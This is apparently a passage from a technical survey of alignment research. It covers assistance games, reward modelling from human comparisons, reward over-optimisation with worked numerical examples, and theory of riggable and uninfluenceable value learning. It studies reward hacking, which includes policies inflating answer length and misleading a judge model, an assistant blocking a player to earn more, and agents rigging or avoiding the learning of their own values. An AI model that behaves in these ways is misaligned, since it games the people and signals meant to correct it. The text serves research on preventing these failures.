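For years researchers solved only toy assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A player sees the blueprint of a house on a small three-dimensional grid. The assistant can't see the blueprint, but it can move around the grid and place or break blocks. Each correct placement or removal adds 1 to the shared reward, and each mistake subtracts 1. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with simulated players and tested them on houses that had not appeared in training.

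They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy using the rewards it receives, but it failed. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan. Here it had to learn to guess the plan and act on its guesses at the same time, from a reward that also varied with the player's moves. Suppose a correct block scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and a policy early in training places the right block 30% of the time. Each attempt then scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while doing nothing scores 0, so the policy learns to do nothing.

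Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change means the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the player from acting so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. This kind of search requires knowing what each move leads to and how much reward it earns, and in this game both depend on a plan the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the search uses those predictions instead. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold stone, placing stone there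 has an expected reward of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The same network also suggests promising moves and estimates how much reward the rest of the game will bring.

The table gives the results with two kinds of simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the first to imitate recordings of five people building houses. The second combines this imitation with planning, which brought its building speed close to that of real people.

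| Assistant | Simulated player | Player's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitation | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | Imitation | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation | 158 | 27% |
| None | Imitation and planning | 245 | – |
| Copy of an expert helper | Imitation and planning | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | Imitation and planning | 179 | 26% |

The player did less work, and the pair finished more of the house. With the imitation player, the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

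Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited real players. After a practice round, each player built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a model that had learned to copy such an expert. Players rated the helpfulness of each assistant on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the copying model 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others of the same kind.

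This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's behaviour and act on it usefully. It is weaker evidence against RLHF, because the copying model represents only the first stage of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the stage that uses human ratings, which they thought hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left. The experiment also did not test clarifying questions, since the assistant could only move, build and break. Finally, training compared the network's guesses with the true blueprint, and no such blueprint exists for what Alice values.

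### Guarantees over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with proven performance when the two players meet again and again. In each of $T$ rounds the person has a preference $\theta^{(t)}$, which may differ from the last, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and observes a shared reward between 0 and 1. The measure of success is assistance regret,

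$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_R^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. The factor $\alpha$ lowers the standard to a fraction of that best total.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set $\alpha$ at $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, and prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably do better unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty arises even if Alice's actions are only signals. If she has fifty possible wishes and five signals, for example, the pair must find five responses that together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is a well-known problem, and even an approximate solution that guarantees more than 63% of the optimum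 is hard to compute.

Against that standard, regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it, and both figures keep shrinking with more rounds. The person's algorithm computes a plan for both players, and she follows her half of it. The method works because she rarely changes her strategy, which gives the assistant time to learn the other half from the rewards.

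Real people do not run such an algorithm, and a real assistant seldom observes the true reward. The proof also requires that the sequence of preferences be settled before play begins. Alice may want different things on different days, but not because of anything the assistant did. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why they need this condition with an example that has three possible wishes, two signals, and a reward of 1 whenever the assistant identifies the wish. Some fixed pair of policies is right in at least two-thirds of the rounds, whatever the sequence. An opponent who picks each wish after studying past play can hold the learners to half, so they fall behind the best pair by a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. The guarantee does not cover a person whose tastes shift under the assistant's influence, though she may be easier to learn from than this worst case because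 she is not trying to defeat the assistant.

### Whether a trained network plays the game

Some researchers who worked on assistance games have lost confidence in them. One who helped develop the theory concluded in 2026 that the formalism had been too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and had not been very fruitful as theory either. By 2022, developers usually trained language models with RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the system and nothing explicitly represents uncertainty about what people want.

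AssistanceZero partly addresses this criticism because it handles far more goals than earlier work did. However, it came from a university laboratory, and its environment is a grid of 1,100 cells with an exact score for every block.

Another objection is that training may not produce the agent the theory describes, which keeps probabilities over $\theta$ and plans with them. Deep learning searches for any network that scores well on the training examples, and many different networks can do so. Some may track what the person wants and narrow it down as she acts, while others may have picked up habits that look the same in training but conflict with her wishes in a new situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the agent's lack of information, because anyone who knew the right reward function could program it in. Engineers do not program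 a goal into a neural network this way. On this view, assistance games are still useful for describing how a system ought to behave once people are using it, but much less useful for working out how to train a system to behave that way.

The Minecraft results leave this question open. AssistanceZero's network predicts the player's goal, and the search used those predictions throughout training. But when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off and let the network choose its moves directly, it performed just as well. Its score alone doesn't show whether it learned to weigh several possible houses or learned shortcuts that work for houses like those in the training set.

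Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model in an assistance game. The actions would be chat messages, and $\theta$ would be a written description of the task. One language model would play the user, who knows the task, and a second would read the finished conversation and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained on whole conversations would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated user would not raise its reward. For a programming task, hidden tests could replace the second model, which would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user had missed. For most other tasks, the reward would be the second model's verdict, so the assistant could still raise its reward by misleading that model.

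## Reward models trained on human judgments of the agent's behaviour

Alice can't specify what makes a good answer to a cooking question, but she can usually say which of two answers is better. Reward modelling needs only these judgments from her. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest case for the approach, and separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

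The case for training reward models on human judgments assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. Similarly, in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed route is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging whether "yes" is correct is as hard as answering the question. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging the easier task again.

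If the assumptions hold, the person does not have to know which of the agent's many actions led to a good result, since the agent learns this through reinforcement learning. The agent can therefore become better at the task than she is, which is hard if she has to demonstrate it. Engineers can also inspect the reward model separately to tell whether an agent has a bad objective or is failing to achieve a good one. For work that nobody can judge unaided, such as a whole novel, Leike and colleagues propose training simpler assistants to help, for example by summarising the plot. They leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate.

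### Judging the current policy

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that an agent can learn from a reward model trained on human judgments of its behaviour. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although nobody had written a reward function for a backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed.

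Throughout training, a program picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to judge, favouring pairs on which several separately fitted reward models disagreed. The person made most of these judgments early in training, but some feedback was always about the current policy's behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The comparisons came from the game's real score, so careless raters cannot explain the failure. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part led to play that did not appear in the early clips. Leike and colleagues report a similar result from later Atari experiments. When researchers froze a fully trained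 reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch, the reward model's score rose while the game score fell sharply.

### How a policy leaves the region people judged

Suppose the true value to Alice of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $6x - x^2$. Its value peaks at 9 for 300 words and falls to 0 at 600. She has only ever compared 100-word answers, worth 5, with 200-word answers, worth 8. She picks the longer one 95% of the time, since $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. A reward model that can only draw a straight line fits these choices perfectly with

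$$\hat r(x) = 2 + 3x.$$

According to this line, a 600-word answer is worth 20.

Suppose the lengths of the policy's initial answers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 150 words and a standard deviation of 50. For the standard objective with penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}$. If the reward is linear in length, this moves the mean length to $1.5 + 0.75/\beta$ hundred words and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

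| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Average length in words | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 150 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 225 | 8.75 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 11 | 8.75 |
| 0.25 | 450 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.125 | 750 | 24.5 | −11.5 |

This is over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. Some training helps, because longer answers are better up to 300 words. The developers can't tell when to stop because they observe only the learned score. Another million comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers would not move the line.

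A few judgments of the current policy's answers would expose the error. Once answers average 450 words, Alice might compare a 400-word answer worth 8 with a 500-word answer worth 5. The reward model predicts that she will choose the longer answer 95% of the time, but she chooses it only 5% of the time. This is the best argument for updating the reward model during training, although it doesn't show whether many such rounds settle on the right answer.

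Real systems do this too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example of a reward model extrapolating badly, and mention trained policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern of over-optimisation in methods that do this, with smaller models relying more heavily on length. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found strong length bias in two methods that learn only which answer won, but not in two that use the reward model's scores directly. This suggests some of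 the bias arises when a method discards information about how much better the winning answer was.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced the person with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

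$$R(d) = d(a - b\,d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R(d) = d(a - b \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. Alice's example follows the first formula exactly, with a gain of $d(2.12 - 0.5d)$.

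Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants mainly to different errors. Random noise in the reward model lowers $a$. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of any rise in the learned score is real and the other half is luck, so true quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the judged answers, as they do with length, and $b$ mostly measures this growth. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they favour the behaviour that training is pushing towards.

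In these experiments the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not give better answers at any given distance from the starting policy. Developers therefore need to know how far they can safely optimise with the data they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true qualities of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that no policy can gain more than

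$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that comparisons help a policy choose only among responses that appeared in them, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The law also implies that ten times as many comparisons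 justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

The theorem assumes that someone picks the pairs before knowing anything about their quality, so it does not cover pairs chosen in light of earlier judgments, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. In some, random mistakes reversed about a third of the gold model's choices, and the peak gain still followed a similar curve. But like Gao's, the experiments used the gold model's scores as the truth, which leaves out systematic errors by raters and any policy that learns to mislead them.

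*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small divergence does not guarantee safety. By the end of training, answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

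*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found no such divergence. Its reward came from a judge model whose stated probabilities had been adjusted to match how often answers were correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable over a run of that length, at least for questions that have an answer key, unlike Alice's questions about what to cook.

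### When the reward model has the wrong form

One might hope that enough data would eventually solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that it need not. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy whose answers people judged, $\pi_i$ the current policy, and $\ell(\theta)$ the usual loss on one comparison for a reward model with settings $\theta$. Two different settings then matter:

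$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[\ell(\theta)], \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\ell(\theta)].$$

Ordinary training approaches $\theta^\circ$, the best fit to the old answers, but the policy should be trained with $\theta^*$, the best fit to the answers it writes now. If some parameter setting reproduced Alice's preferences exactly, it would be the best fit to both sets of answers. A straight-line reward model cannot reproduce her curved preferences, so its best slope depends on which answer lengths are compared. Per 100 words, the best slope is 3 for comparisons between 100 and 200 words, and −1 for comparisons between 300 words, worth 9, and 400 words, worth 8. Unlimited old comparisons would only make the estimate of 3 more precise, and unlimited training of the policy on that slope would make its answers ever longer. Neural networks are far more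 flexible than a line, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that these networks also generally cannot represent human judgment exactly.

Their remedy reuses the old judgments. After training the policy for a while, engineers calculate how much more likely the current policy is than the original one to produce each judged pair. For a winning answer $a_w$ and a losing answer $a_l$ to prompt $s$, the weight is

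$$w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}.$$

They refit the reward model on the same answers and judgments, multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight. The policy then trains on the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy. After more training, they can reweight the same data and refit again.

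Suppose Alice's old data had included some longer answers. The original policy wrote 100-word and 200-word answers 40% of the time each, and 300-word and 400-word answers 10% of the time each. The current policy writes the two shorter lengths 10% of the time each and the two longer lengths 40% of the time each. Ignoring other pairs, the old data has 1,600 comparisons between 100 and 200 words and 100 between 300 and 400 words. Each short pair gets a weight of $0.1^2/0.4^2 = 1/16$, and each long pair gets $0.4^2/0.1^2 = 16$, so the short pairs now count as 100 comparisons and the long pairs as 1,600. Without the weights, the longer answer won 91% of the time and the fitted slope is 2.3. With them, it won 31% of the time and the slope is −0.8, so the policy stops making its answers longer.

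The correction makes the fit less reliable. In the example, 94% of the total weight rests on 100 comparisons, and by a standard formula the 1,700 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 113 unweighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the extra loss from fitting on $N$ comparisons is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},$$

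where $W$ is the largest possible weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. Both terms grow in proportion to $W$. With a largest weight of 16, it takes 256 times as many comparisons to bring the second term back to its unweighted size.

Reweighting cannot supply missing judgments, either. If Alice had compared only 100-word and 200-word answers, no choice of weights would have shown that the curve turns down. The probability that she prefers one answer to the other also cancels out of the formula, because it is assumed to be the same under both policies. The method therefore corrects covariate shift, where different answers turn up, but not concept shift. If the assistant's answers had changed what Alice likes, her old judgments would be out of date, and reweighting would still use them.

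### What the correction achieved

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts and on short chatbot requests, with a gold model in place of human raters. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response. For the corrected version, they refitted the reward model twice after the original fit.

| Task | Policy model | Standard training | With correction |
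|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot. Only the first row is an average over several runs. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the judgments instead, the score for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

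It is less clear that the weights caused these gains. In a separate run on summaries, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model achieved about two-thirds of that improvement, reaching 67.5%. The remaining 4.2-point difference is based on a single run of each version.

The weights were also far milder than the theory prescribes, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and smoothed them further to limit the variance. Even without the extra smoothing, reweighting would make a pair that the current policy was $e^{100}$ times as likely to produce count only about 1.1 times as much. So the experiments are good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence that reweighting repaired the reward model. Fresh judgments would repair it more directly but take more of raters'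 time. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining on fresh judgments slows over-optimisation, with diminishing gains.

### The state of the rater

New judgments help only if they measure what the reward model is meant to learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose working conditions change their preferences. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort where she would once have preferred practical advice.

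Let $p_0$ be the usual probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer, $f$ the share of judgments made in the altered state, and $\delta$ the change in preference that this state causes. The data then show a preference of

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If 20% of judgments come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. Under the standard objective, the best policy then multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is a factor of about 3.3, so a policy that would have given the two answers equally often gives the comforting one 77% of the time, a 27-point shift in behaviour from a three-point shift in the data.

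Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Shared conditions also make raters' judgments correlated, so the data contain less information than the number of raters suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift, but makes it harder to measure.

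Refitting the reward model on the current policy's answers would not help if the raters making the new judgments were equally strained. It could even make the problem worse, since the policy generates part of what they read. Reweighting would not help either, because the weights depend on the answers, not on who judged them or when.

This is still a hypothesis, and the figures for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite no direct evidence that such strain has altered the preference data behind any particular model. They propose checking whether raters increasingly favour comforting answers as their exposure to distressing material grows, which would require companies' private records. The hypothesis would be weakened if preferences stayed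 stable over time after accounting for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions.

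## When an agent can steer what it learns

Developers who train reward models usually fit the model first, then train the policy on it. But an agent that learns its reward function while it acts can consider how its actions will affect what it learns. If one goal is easier to achieve than another, the agent may gain by learning the easier one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, called this motivated value selection. An agent that learns its values from people's answers could choose whom to ask, ask when they are tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it prefers.

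An agent has no such reason to bias what it learns about facts. An assistant that plans picnics needs an accurate weather forecast, because a biased one won't keep the picnic dry. But if Alice's answer determines what counts as a good picnic, the assistant can raise its score by getting her to describe one that is easy to arrange.

### Present values and future values

Armstrong borrows an example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes and that it should cause deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 if it is the right thing to produce. Before acting, the agent can ask which is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

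Suppose the agent judges future outcomes by its current values, which are split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it expects to make one cake or cause three deaths with equal probability, which is worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5, so it refuses to ask. The agent's mistake is to apply its current uncertainty to actions it would take only after that uncertainty was resolved. By the values it would hold when it acted, asking is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$.

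Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same conflict as an inconsistency between an agent's definition and its utility function. His agent computes its utility function from its model of the world and is designed to recompute that function as the model improves. The agent may calculate that it would do better, by its current and less accurate utility function, if it removed those updates from its design. Hibbard prefers his broader description because the conflict can also involve other parts of a design. For example, an agent that maximises utility subject to a constraint has a reason to remove the constraint.

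Dewey's value learner avoids this mistake because it scores each possible history by the values that the evidence in that history would support. But it can still choose not to hear an answer it can already predict. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided and it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given up some utility to ask.

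To rule this out, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every $u$ and every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent can expect to learn something, but it can't expect its values to move in a particular direction. Ordinary Bayesian learning about facts has this property, as when Alice's choice between a salad and a burger left the assistant's average belief at 0.5. An agent that is sure to hear "cake" must therefore already value cakes. London and Mohseni's reflection theorem rests on a similar condition.

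Even this condition leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. With evenly divided values, it expects $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the right option is the harder one. If it listens, it will make one of the right thing, worth 1, so it would rather not listen. Yet cakes and deaths are equally likely to be right whether it listens or not, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it applies given any fact $h$:

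$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h).$$

For instance, given that cakes are easy, the probability that cakes are right must be the same whether or not the agent asks. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent in general, and he suspected the condition might be too strong to be useful.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

Armstrong and colleagues developed these ideas into a general theory in 2020. Their agent takes $n$ actions and receives an observation after each, which produces a complete history $h_n$. A learning process $\rho$ is any rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability once the history is complete:

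$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The definition is very broad. It covers asking Alice what she wants, but it also covers a rule under which an agent writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and then treats the writing as its instructions. That rule comes from *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the theory.

The agent does not know which environment $\mu$ it is in, where an environment is a complete account of how the world responds to actions. Its starting probabilities over environments are $\xi$. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

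$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent learns about it by learning which world it is in. Its actions affect how much it finds out, but they can't change which reward function is right.

Unriggability is a condition on averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$ be the average reward function that the agent holds at the end of a history. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history $h_m$, the sum

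$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The sum covers every way the history could continue, weighted by how likely the policy makes it. If all policies give the same sum, no policy can shift the expected result of learning. If two policies give different sums, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Substituting the definition of uninfluenceable learning into the sum gives, for each reward function,

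$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The policy drops out of the right-hand side because the agent's later beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs.

Finally, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

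This formula scores each history by the reward functions the agent would have learned in it. If the learning process is riggable, the agent can increase its value by changing which reward functions it learns.

### Which parent to ask

In the main example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn rewards. Whether the child can steer this process depends on what it believes about its parents.

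| What the child believes | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely from each | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

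If the parents agree, the right career is already settled, and asking either of them reveals it.

If they answer independently, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't influence the expected result. But no fact about the world settles the right career. In one possible case, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that banking is right, without knowing what the father would have said. Banking must therefore be right even in the case where he would have said "doctor". By the same argument, if the child asks the father and he says "doctor", medicine must be right in that case too. They can't both be right, so no rule $\eta$ exists.

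If the child knows that the parents disagree, it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Banking pays more, so it asks the mother and learns nothing from her answer.

### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable agent may accept a penalty to choose its goal. Suppose the child knows its parents disagree, and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function |
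|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 higher in both columns. But a child who asks the mother learns the banker's function and scores 9, while one who asks the father learns the doctor's function and scores 1, so the child asks the mother. It would do so for any penalty below 9. The result also depends on the scale of the two functions. If the doctor's function were multiplied by 20, the child would ask the father.

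Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also consider relabelling a process, which replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. They prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

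The proof builds such a relabelling. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, $a$ and $a'$, lead to different expected reward functions. The relabelling gives these two functions the following values:

| | After action $a$ | After action $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function the agent expects to learn after $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| Function the agent expects to learn after $a'$ | −1 | 0 |

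Every reward function now gives 1 more after $a'$ than after $a$, but the agent chooses $a$ because it expects 1 from $a$ and 0 from $a'$. The theorem shows that nothing in the learning process prevents a riggable agent from throwing reward away. Whether it does so depends on which rewards happen to be attached to which goals. Without the penalty, for example, the child who asks the mother loses nothing.

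A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post on the same problem, imagines an agent that can give someone heroin or first ask whether he wants it. If it gives him the drug, it sees his ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, he refuses, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores 2 higher under both functions, but the agent scores each action with the function it would learn by taking that action, so it compares 5 with 1 and gives him the drug.

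The commenter suggests that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. If it assigned the two functions equal probability, giving the drug would be worth 2 and asking would be worth 4, so it would ask. Christiano and colleagues seem to have trained their agents this way in 2017. The post's author replies that the current estimate already depends on the agent's earlier actions. An agent that chooses this way may also have no incentive to seek information about its values, like the agent that would not ask about cake. That matters less when developers collect the feedback themselves and retrain the agent afterwards, because the agent then doesn't need an incentive to seek it.

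### Reversing the goal without changing the odds

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides, so that an agent playing white would be rewarded if white doesn't win.

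Pressing the button leaves each reward function with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose, ignoring draws, that the agent would win half its games by trying to win and lose 99% of them by trying to lose. Pressing the button then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99. The button changes which reward function goes with which side, just as the reliable source in the cake example linked the right option to the harder one. Armstrong's stricter 2015 condition would forbid this, because if the coin lands heads, pressing the button changes the probability that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0.

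Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests comparing uninfluenceable learning to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and unriggable learning to one that has no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but it affects every patient. Likewise, when the parents answer independently, the choice of which parent to ask changes the child's career whenever they disagree, but these changes cancel out on average.

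Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every complete history, though its set of environments may differ. Every policy therefore has the same value under both processes, so the same policy is best.

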